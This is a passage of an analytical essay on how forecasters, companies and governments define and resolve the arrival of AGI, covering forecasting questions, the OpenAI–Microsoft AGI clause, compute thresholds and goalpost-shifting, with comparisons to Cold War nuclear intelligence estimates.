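The question's author anticipated some of this by letting a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can meet the criteria settle the question, so nobody has to run the tests. If people dispute the result, the author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The question can therefore be settled by a company's declaration or a panel of three, which the list of tests was supposed to replace.

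The arrival date is uncertain as well. The question resolves to the first day somebody publicly describes the system "and its capabilities". Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 and a hobbyist shows in 2029 that the same model can finish the game. Readers of the rule could disagree about whether the system arrived in 2026 or 2029.

At the end of October 2025 the median forecast for this question was 17 October 2027. Like Ana's 35%, this date combines guesses about when a system will be good enough, when somebody will bother to demonstrate it, and how strictly the judges will read the rules, so it isn't simply the date when forecasters expect a machine to become capable of these four things. A forecaster who thinks existing models could already pass might still sensibly answer 2027.

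Passing would also show less than the original title implied. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes taking an existing model such as GPT-5 and training it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as unified because it would be one network and could explain its answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at everything else. This objection leaves out the Turing test, which is harder to prepare for because the judges can ask anything. The post on the Loebner Prize rates it the hardest of the four for this reason.

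Metaculus has a more demanding question about the "first general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its rules, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which both sides can send text, images and audio. The tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". At the end of October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, more than five and a half years after the median for the easier list. Most of that gap presumably comes from the difference in rules.

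Some people doubt that the harder list is hard enough. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, a handful of traders in the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. The market's author will settle it based on whether he feels comfortable calling the system that meets the list AGI, so the outcome depends on one person's sense of the word.

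The choice of list matters beyond the question itself because Metaculus also asks what will happen after AGI, including about world economic growth five years later and whether humans will be extinct by then. If those questions took their starting date from the easier list, and a specially trained model met it in 2027, forecasters would be predicting the world in 2032 after an event that might have changed very little.

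### A vote of experts

A question writer can let people who will see the system settle the question, instead of choosing tests in advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that took this approach, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The respondents belonged to the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

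The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

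The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People may take 2050 to be the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the condition changes that. A forecaster who gave both of the median expert's answers would have these overall probabilities:

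| By | Chance if a majority ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Such a forecaster would not reach a 50% probability until the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because the person who gave the median probability may not be the person who gave the median year.

A vote has an advantage over a list of tests, because the panelists can judge a kind of system that nobody foresaw when the institute wrote the question. If a model passes every exam but can't hold down a job, they can say so. The clairvoyant could also settle the question easily by counting the votes.

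But the votes record when experts are persuaded, which may be years after the system can do the work, or years before if they are too easily impressed. The definition makes such errors more likely because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, from tax law to air traffic control. Nobody is going to compare a system with skilled professionals on 90% of the tasks in every one of them. The panelists would have to go by their general impression, and people with the same evidence could easily vote differently.

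The respondents may not all have had the same definition in mind. A footnote to the institute's post describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than 95% of accountants but worse than the best one would meet the main text's definition for accountancy but not the footnote's. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit. If some respondents answered one version and some the other, the median of 2050 mixes two readings, much as Ana did.

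The question also depends on a panel that may no longer exist by the time it is needed. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP as a three-year survey, and half of the forecast lies beyond 2050. So respondents have to imagine which experts the institute would have recruited by then and what they would think.

A forecast about a panel can easily be mistaken for a forecast about the world. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier LEAP question, in which the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. A respondent who is certain that 30% of them will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even though she thinks there is no chance that most of them will. Her answer therefore does not mean that she sees a 30%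 chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed out this problem, the institute revised its report. Its 2026 question instead asks for the probability that a majority agrees.

In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of 2026, and events began to answer the question before the survey closed. The figure on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, though the chart that Naam reproduced shows about four hours. The respondents learned within weeks that they had been too cautious about the pace, much as the CIA did in 1949. Nobody will be able to check their AGI forecasts this way for a long time, if ever.

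### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason than any forecaster to settle when AGI arrives, because a lot of money depended on it. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). In return, it got rights to use OpenAI's pre-AGI technology only.

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in 2023 that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI.

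Under the contract, OpenAI decided whether Microsoft lost its rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely to get out of the arrangement. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a profit test of about $100 billion, which may have been meant to limit this risk. But the test depended on whether OpenAI's systems were able to generate those profits, and somebody would still have had to judge that.

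On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms (OpenAI 2025). OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI.

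The panel removed the most obvious problem, that OpenAI was judging its own claim to have reached AGI. It could have stopped a premature declaration but done nothing about a late one, because, as the companies described the process, it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI's announcement did not name the experts or explain what standard they would apply. The companies had also begun to hedge by giving some of Microsoft's rights an end date that would apply even if nobody declared AGI.

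In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Two months later the companies changed the contract again. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence is no longer exclusive but still runs through 2032. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes from the phrase about technology progress that, as far as he can tell, the AGI clause is no longer in effect. He notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

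| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence, which excludes AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing, since the licence and the payments end on fixed dates |

A fixed date passes the clairvoyance test, but 2030 and 2032 have no connection with what the technology can do. Such dates may suit two companies that mainly need to know who pays whom, but a forecaster learns nothing about AI from a licence's expiry date.

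A forecaster could instead ask whether OpenAI will declare AGI by a certain date. Metaculus asked whether the company would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as no. Such a question is easy to settle because it concerns a company's announcement, but that announcement depends on the company's interests as well as its models. Under the 2023 terms, a declaration would have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's newest systems. Since April 2026, OpenAI would apparently gain no such advantage. That spring, forecasters should therefore have lowered their probability of a declaration, even though OpenAI's models had not become worse.

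Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and have said that they will "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder. A clairvoyant who could see the future could predict whether they will claim success, but not whether they will have succeeded, because nobody has yet said what would count as success.

### Counting the computation

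The October 2025 terms also contained a rule that did not require anyone to recognise AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power. Computing power is easier to check than intelligence, and forecasters have used it in the same way.

The best example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Forecasters give one probability that an American organisation will train a model using at least 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOPs) by 1 June 2027, and another for everyone else. A FLOP is one calculation, such as an addition, on a pair of numbers. When the question opened in September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest model so far, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, half the threshold.

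A dispute about the threshold would matter less here than it does for AGI, because nobody claims that anything special happens at 10^27. The initiative cites two estimates of how quickly the computation behind the largest models used to double, 3.4 months and about six months. By the formula for thresholds, raising the bar from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 would delay the date by one doubling, and raising it to 10^28 would delay it by 3.3 doublings, or between 11 and 20 months at those rates.

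The rules for settling the question are unusually complete:

- A developer's own statement of how much computation it used takes precedence.
- If the developer gives no figure, the initiative waits for an estimate from Epoch AI.
- If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, the initiative consults experts or other research organisations.
- The model must have a publication date no later than 31 May 2027.
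- If it turns out that a model from before the question opened had already reached the threshold, the initiative voids the question.

Even so, the rules don't specify whether to count the experiments a developer runs before the final training run or the further training it does afterward. A clairvoyant who knew every calculation on every chip might therefore have to ask what to include. She could still answer the question without asking, because she would also know what developers will announce and what Epoch AI will estimate, and these determine the answer. Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence rating, but the initiative ignores the ratings, so even an estimate labeled speculative can produce a yes. In practice, people are forecasting a published figure, which may differ from the true one.

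In mid-December 2025 the crowd gave an 81% chance that an American organisation would complete a very large training run and a 55% chance that a non-U.S. one would, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. These figures are a fairly definite forecast of who will be able and willing to pay for such runs. They don't show whether China will do it, since "non-U.S." includes every other country. A Chinese company that trained such a model in secret and never published it would not count, so the question would miss it, just as some lists of nuclear powers leave out Israel.

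The larger problem with the question is that it measures computation, which is an input, rather than what a model can do. It covers models of any type, so an image generator would count as much as a model that can do research. Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation, so a model below the threshold in 2027 may well be more capable than one above it in 2026. The CIA's analysts likewise worked from an input when they used uranium ore to estimate Soviet progress toward a bomb. They got the quantity of ore wrong, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of computation are probably much better. But an official who treated 10^27 operations as a sign that AGI was near would still have to judge how computation relates to AGI, and no resolution criteria cover that judgment.

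A question with a measurable threshold can also fail because the government stops measuring. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that some model had taken at least 10^26 operations to train. The forecast stood at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. President Trump took office that day and revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs of this size, which probably explains the annulment. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training Grok 4 later that year took several times as many operations as the threshold, so the forecasters may have been right about the technology but wrong to expect the government to keep checking.

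Another Metaculus question, *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025), fixes a date instead of a threshold. It asks how much more computation the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have taken than the largest from an authoritarian one. This is closer to what officials want to know about a rival, and nobody has to decide when anything arrives. The question still depends on which countries count as authoritarian, but that is unlikely to be controversial for China and the United States. A bigger weakness is that the same difference means less as models grow. If the leader's model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a gap of 10^26 would mean the rival had used half as much. If the leader's had taken 10^28, the same gap would put the rival only 1% behind.

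## When a changed standard is goalpost-shifting

Suppose a model passes all four tests in Metaculus's question in 2027. Someone who made a forecast when the question still had AGI in its title could say that AGI had arrived, and a critic could reply that the tests had turned out to be too easy. The critic may have a good reason, or may only dislike the conclusion that AGI has arrived.

Goalpost-shifting means changing the standard for a milestone because of the answer that the old standard gave or was about to give. An honest revision can change a standard by just as much. The difference lies in people's reasons, which outsiders can't see, but they can see what people do and ask:

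- Is the reason for the change independent of the result? The best evidence is that somebody wrote the reason down before anyone knew the result.
- Do the people who changed the standard apply the new one to every rival, and to past cases?
- Do they still report the result under the old standard?

The Air Force did well on all of these when it lowered the alert threshold for its filter papers in 1949. It made the change weeks before the Soviet test, so the test can't have been the reason. It applied the new threshold to every paper from every flight, and the technicians recorded the actual counts, so anyone could still apply the old one.

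These checks don't show that a new standard is a good one, only that nobody bent it to fit a particular answer.

It also matters whether readers can tell which way a change moves the date. Suppose an office says AI "can write software" once a model scores 80% on some benchmark. Raising the bar to 90% can only move the date later, and lowering it to 70% can only move it earlier, so readers can easily work out whom the change helps. But the office could also keep the phrase "can write software" and start judging by the share of companies' code that AI writes. That could move the date either way, and people who read only the headline may not notice the change.

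### North Korea, 1983 to 2006

American assessments of North Korea changed in this way over two decades. Hymans collects the statements:

| Year | Statement or event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The CIA has no basis for believing that North Korea has the facilities or materials to "develop and test" nuclear weapons |
| 1993 | A joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies gives a "better than even" chance that North Korea already has one or two weapons |
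| 2002 | The CIA tells Congress that North Korea "has one and possibly two weapons" |
| 2005 | James Kelly, who has just left the State Department's top job for East Asia, says that a test "would just tell us what we already know" |
| 2006 | North Korea's first test yields between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, the weakest first test in history |
| 2008 | North Korea hands over about 18,000 pages of technical records |

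North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon by 1993, but the analysts believed that it had extracted enough plutonium for a bomb and meant to use it, and they treated that as having a weapon. Hymans concludes that they had changed the indicator from a test to a significant quantity of material. The 1983 sentence is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because it mentions materials as well as testing, and analysts who saw neither would have answered no under either standard. The two standards led to different answers only in 1993.

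Between 1993 and 2002, by contrast, the CIA kept the same indicator but stopped mentioning the odds. It also told Congress that the United States had held this view "since the early 1990s", although the 1993 estimate gave only a probability and the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from it.

The reason for looking at plutonium did not depend on North Korea, since Wohlstetter had argued in 1979 that a test comes too late to be a useful warning. But analysts applied the new standard unevenly. Japan also had enough material, but nobody in Washington said that it had the bomb. If North Korea's apparent intentions justified the difference, then the standard was material plus a judgment about intentions, and the 2002 sentence mentions neither. Hymans also points out that Joseph Cirincione, a prominent analyst, used both indicators in the same book, counting tests when he praised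 the NPT as a great success and material when he worried about its future.

Readers in 2002 could still work out the answer under the old standard, because everyone knew that North Korea hadn't tested a nuclear weapon. But they could not work out the odds from the CIA's sentence.

Governments had a serious reason to want an earlier warning. If they waited for a test, it would be too late to prevent one, while acting on plutonium and being wrong might waste only some diplomatic effort. Hymans sums up this attitude as better safe than sorry. It justifies acting on the plutonium, but the CIA could have recommended the same action while reporting that North Korea might have enough material for one or two bombs and had not tested any. In 2004 a reporter asked ElBaradei whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them, and he replied, "What's the difference?" The weak explosion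 two years later suggested a large difference between having the material and having a working weapon.

The CIA had thought North Korea made the material for its bombs before 1992, but according to reports about the 2008 records, it had removed no plutonium from its reactor by then. So the analysts were probably wrong about the plutonium as well as about what North Korea could do with it. In the Soviet case, analysts who reasoned from uranium ore made the opposite mistake and expected the bomb later than it came.

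Hymans changes the standard himself. He holds that North Korea remained a non-nuclear state after its 2006 test, "in spite of itself", because the explosion was so feeble. On the traditional count it became a nuclear power that October, so he has raised the standard from a test to a successful test. He does this fairly openly, giving the yield so that readers can apply the traditional count, and he treats India's small explosion of 1974 in much the same way. But he likes tests because they leave little to argue about, and people can argue at length about whether a test succeeded.

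### Two red lines for Iran

The American and Israeli governments disagreed in 2012 over when to use force against Iran's nuclear programme. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, compare their red lines, the points at which each threatened to act. President Obama's red line was Iran "having a nuclear weapon". Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was Iran having the capability to build one, which his government took to mean enough material and know-how to make a bomb in a few weeks.

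In September 2012 Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb during a speech at the United Nations. Israeli officials said the line stood for 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, which Iran might have by the following spring. Weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Hymans and Gratias estimate that Iran would have needed another one to two months to turn the 240 kilograms into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, if every step went according to plan, after which it would still have had to build the bomb.

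Hymans and Gratias trace the two governments' disagreement to a forecast about whether Iran would test a bomb if it built one. Little of the argument was about how much uranium Iran had. If Iran would assemble weapons in secret, as Israel had, then the uranium was the last thing outsiders could reliably watch. Robert Gates, who had been Obama's defense secretary, said he didn't know how anyone could verify that a state at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. But he and others thought American intelligence would easily spot preparations for a full test, so if Iran was going to test, Obama's line gave enough warning.

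Hymans and Gratias collected Iran's record with ballistic missiles to find out which was more likely. Iran regularly tested new missiles before giving them to its forces, and from this and other evidence they conclude that it would probably test a bomb too. They consider Obama's line easier to defend. The missile record is suggestive at best, since launching a missile does a government far less diplomatic damage than exploding a nuclear device.

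The Israeli line doesn't look like goalpost-shifting. The argument about verification didn't depend on how much uranium Iran had in 2012. A warning line has to lie somewhere ahead of the present, so it isn't very suspicious that the 240 kilograms lay only months ahead of Iran's stockpile. Moving the line each time Iran came near it would be stronger evidence, and Israel made that harder to do quietly by announcing an amount that inspectors could weigh. The Israeli government also kept the word "capability" and didn't claim that Iran would have a bomb once it had the uranium, a distinction the CIA had treated less carefully with North Korea in 2002.

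The line did worse as a rule that applied equally to every country. The NPT lets states enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, as Iran often pointed out, and nobody threatened Japan over its stocks of nuclear material. Netanyahu's supporters would say that Iran's intentions were different. They may have been, but a 240-kilogram limit measures only uranium, so whoever draws the line has to judge intentions separately.

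Hymans and Gratias add that a hard line may be useful in negotiations even if the reasoning behind it is poor. A government might choose a threshold to influence Iran, which is a legitimate way to choose a threat but a bad way to decide whether a country has the bomb.

### Raising the bar for machines

People who work on AI have long complained that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, whether in chess, the board game Go or conversation.

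Hofstadter's own case shows that such a change can be honest. In the same book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. His reason plainly depended on the result. But the result had shown him that chess was a poor indicator of general intelligence, because Deep Blue played by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Anyone could confirm this, including people who wanted Deep Blue to be intelligent. Hofstadter also admitted that his earlier guess had been wrong.

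It can be fair to drop an indicator after a machine passes it, but only if one can show how the machine passed without the ability the indicator was meant to detect.

This is harder to show with language models, which can attempt almost any question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality is separate from skill. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at only a narrow task. He thinks many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, a machine far better than people, which would mean the standard has risen a lot.

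But the people who promoted the term AGI when it was still obscure don't agree that machines have met their standards either. One, Ben Goertzel, has used GPT-6 Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but has no creative spark. Another, Joscha Bach, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Nobody can say how far the standard has moved, because these pioneers never agreed on one.

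ARC Prize deliberately makes its benchmark harder. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on this version in its most expensive setting. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, on 24 March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, followed on 25 March 2026. Someone whose model had just passed could easily see this as moving the goalposts.

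There is a strong case for replacing a test once models score close to full marks on it, because it can no longer rank them or show whether they are still improving. ARC Prize says its benchmarks must advance along with AI, since they are meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which is more than any one of its tests measures.

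ARC Prize's conduct mostly supports its case:

- It published lessons from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, when models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2.
- When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when Astra nearly got one, so it had not invented the caveat for Astra.
- It had guessed that people would keep an advantage in how few moves they needed. Astra, with OpenAI's tools, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its guess had been wrong.

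ARC Prize also changed a rule after OpenAI objected, in July 2026, to the set-up used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software built for the benchmark was off limits but that general settings open to all of a company's customers were fair. The change was a response to a result, and it helped OpenAI. But any rival can use the same rule, and ARC Prize still publishes the scores from its standard set-up.

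The remaining objection is that AI can never pass the last test if somebody always writes a harder one. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI is here once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard the series of tests could end, but the date would depend on how hard people look for such tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is confident that they still exist. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would "eat [his] hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

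ARC Prize is also considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which most people could not pass. If the next benchmark includes such tests, a model's failure would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary people, and ARC Prize would have raised its standard, whatever it had said about its definition.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back and settle on Astra as the moment it arrived. When a reporter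 asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus describing the post as an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". ARC Prize, whose test OpenAI had emphasized, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop thought the evidence was still lacking, according to TNW. On 10 September AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a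 threshold.

One can still compare Brockman's claim with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which rests on economically valuable work. OpenAI tests such work with GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval score in the launch materials, but acknowledges that a missing score proves nothing and that GDPval's short tasks fall well short of whole jobs. Other scores fit the Charter's definition badly. 吴 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When Has AGI Really Arrived?"), contrasts Astra's 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office procedures, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks.

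Brockman left the Charter's definition in place and made his claim without using it or replacing it with a lower standard. If OpenAI had announced that 40% on AutomationBench was enough, critics could have asked why 40%, and whether a rival's model had got there first. They can't ask those questions about a "spiritual concept", so his claim is harder to criticise than a lower standard would be, and it tells people less.

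Huang is easier to judge because he had made the claim before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported at the time in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* According to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Fridman had asked about an AI that could start a company and run it until it was worth a billion dollars. TechSpot (2026) notes that Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in March and cited Astra in September. If AGI had arrived by March, it could not arrive again in September. Huang changed his indicator without giving a reason or mentioning his earlier date.

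OpenAI also changed some of the figures behind the claim after publishing them. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the launch page and found five altered figures. The listed rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that a draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the page later gave 99.9%. Both are ARC Prize results from different reasoning settings, but OpenAI's page showed only the higher one.

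Forrester, a consultancy, took more care than either executive. It published criteria for four stages of AGI in August 2025, 13 months before Astra, so nobody can accuse it of fitting them to Astra. It judged that Astra just about met the first stage. But that stage requires only a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is far from what most people mean by "general". Forrester also said the stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought possible, although its own forecast had been 2026 to 2030.

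Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the goalposts the other way. Marcus helped write the definition on which GPT-5 scored 57%, and he now also cites ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. If Marcus fixed the ten before Astra came out, he didn't invent them to exclude it. But a critic with two standards can always use the one that the latest model fails, so he should say how Astra does on both. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes a similar charge against people who think AGI is here, arguing that one recent paper finds AGI only by redefining what the term has historically meant. The pioneers agreed so little that the historical meaning may be harder to pin down than he allows.

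### Who gains

Huang's company sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. His post credited 100,000 of them, though an earlier version said 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). It also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). 吴 thinks the post was meant to suggest that buying a great deal of computing power produces a leap in intelligence. OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March, gains from seeming to own something bigger than a good chatbot. Since its AGI clause with Microsoft ended, it can also make such claims with little consequence. These interests are a good reason to ask for a definition, though they don't make the claims false.

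People who deny that AGI has arrived can have interests too. A critic may have a reputation or a bet at stake, and a company may want to avoid duties tied to AGI. For example, OpenAI has promised to assist a rival that gets close to AGI first, so a high bar for AGI would suit OpenAI if such a rival appeared, although a low bar suited it in September.

A company's low standard for AGI also applies to its competitors. If Astra is AGI, then a Chinese model as good as Astra will be AGI too. China would have one in January 2027 if it lags by four months, and in September 2027 if it lags by a year. Anyone who welcomes the "AGI era" in America has therefore forecast, perhaps unintentionally, that China will reach AGI within about a year. By the 2023 standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Chinese companies probably have AGI already, since they too build language models that can take on almost any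 question.

Officials and lobbyists often avoid this by using one standard at home and another abroad. Someone who wants a bigger research budget or fewer rules for American companies has reason to say China is close behind, and can cite the benchmark on which Chinese models do best. Someone defending existing limits on chip sales to China has reason to say it is far behind, and can cite its companies' shortage of computing power. Governments did the same with nuclear weapons. American officials who said that North Korea had held bombs since the early 1990s were in effect saying that it got them before George W. Bush took office, so a test during his presidency would look less like a failure of his policy. Kelly, who had helped to run that policy, said he had never worried about a test.

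Sometimes the rival itself wants to seem close, as the Soviet government did in 1949 when it hinted that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

### Excuses for missed forecasts

People also move a standard to protect a forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes what they said when events went against them. They often argued that:

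- They were only wrong about the timing, and the event would still come.
- It had nearly happened. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the coup of August 1991, which for a few days looked as if it might save the old order.
- Something had intervened that nobody could have foreseen.
- The conditions they had attached to the forecast had never been met.
- They had made the right mistake, because overestimating an enemy is safer than underestimating one.

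Any of these can be true. Tetlock treats them as defences because experts whose forecasts had failed used them much more than experts whose forecasts had come true, who rarely said that they had nearly been wrong.

Hillenkoetter used the excuse about timing before Congress in October 1949. Defenders of the North Korean estimates could say that the error was the better one to make. This defense is more convincing from people who announce their bias in advance, as Arneson did with the Soviet estimate of July 1949. The CIA included no such warning in its flat statement to Congress in 2002.

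Tetlock chose questions with clear outcomes, so his experts could make excuses for a failed forecast but had to accept that it had failed. Forecasters of AGI can dispute the failure itself. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026 can claim to have been right by citing Brockman's briefing, and someone who predicted that language models would never get there can claim the same by citing ARC Prize's reply. Hillenkoetter could choose which of his agency's two dates to defend, but he could not tell the senators that the device exploded in Kazakhstan didn't count as a bomb.

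## Whether decisions need a sharp line

An official who asks when China will reach AGI usually wants to know when to do something, such as tighten export controls or start a crash programme at home. A date helps only if the right decision changes when the date arrives. In their 2025 essay on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that with AGI it doesn't. Their argument starts from the atomic bomb and goes roughly like this:

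1. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, because nobody could doubt an explosion and because the bomb's effects came quickly.
2. Nobody will be able to observe the arrival of AGI, because no level of capability has any special significance.
3. AGI won't have immediate effects either, because businesses and public services will take decades to adopt it.
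4. So when a company announces that it has built AGI, nobody has a reason to do anything differently.

The claim about the bomb fits August 1945 better than August 1949. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war within days. The first Soviet test had much smaller immediate effects, since the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons more than two years later. Truman nevertheless responded by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb four months after announcing the test. So a milestone can give a government reason to act well before the milestone has practical effects, because it shows what is coming.

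The second claim holds up well for AGI as a whole, since somebody has to choose which abilities count and at what level. But people can observe narrower things, such as whether a model breaks into a test network, and some of those may be worth acting on.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the third claim with history. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. This history is a reasonable guide to how hospitals and tax offices will use AI, but a footnote excludes military AI from the essay's analysis. An intelligence agency with a model that is good at hacking presumably needs some computers and a small trained staff, and can start long before the rest of the economy has reorganised.

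The conclusion was too strong even for business when it was published. A declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have mattered to Microsoft then, because the contract between the two companies attached consequences to it. A legislature could likewise attach duties to the word "AGI", although it would then need a definition that a court could apply. The argument still supports the narrower claim that the word gives nobody a reason to act unless somebody has attached a consequence to it.

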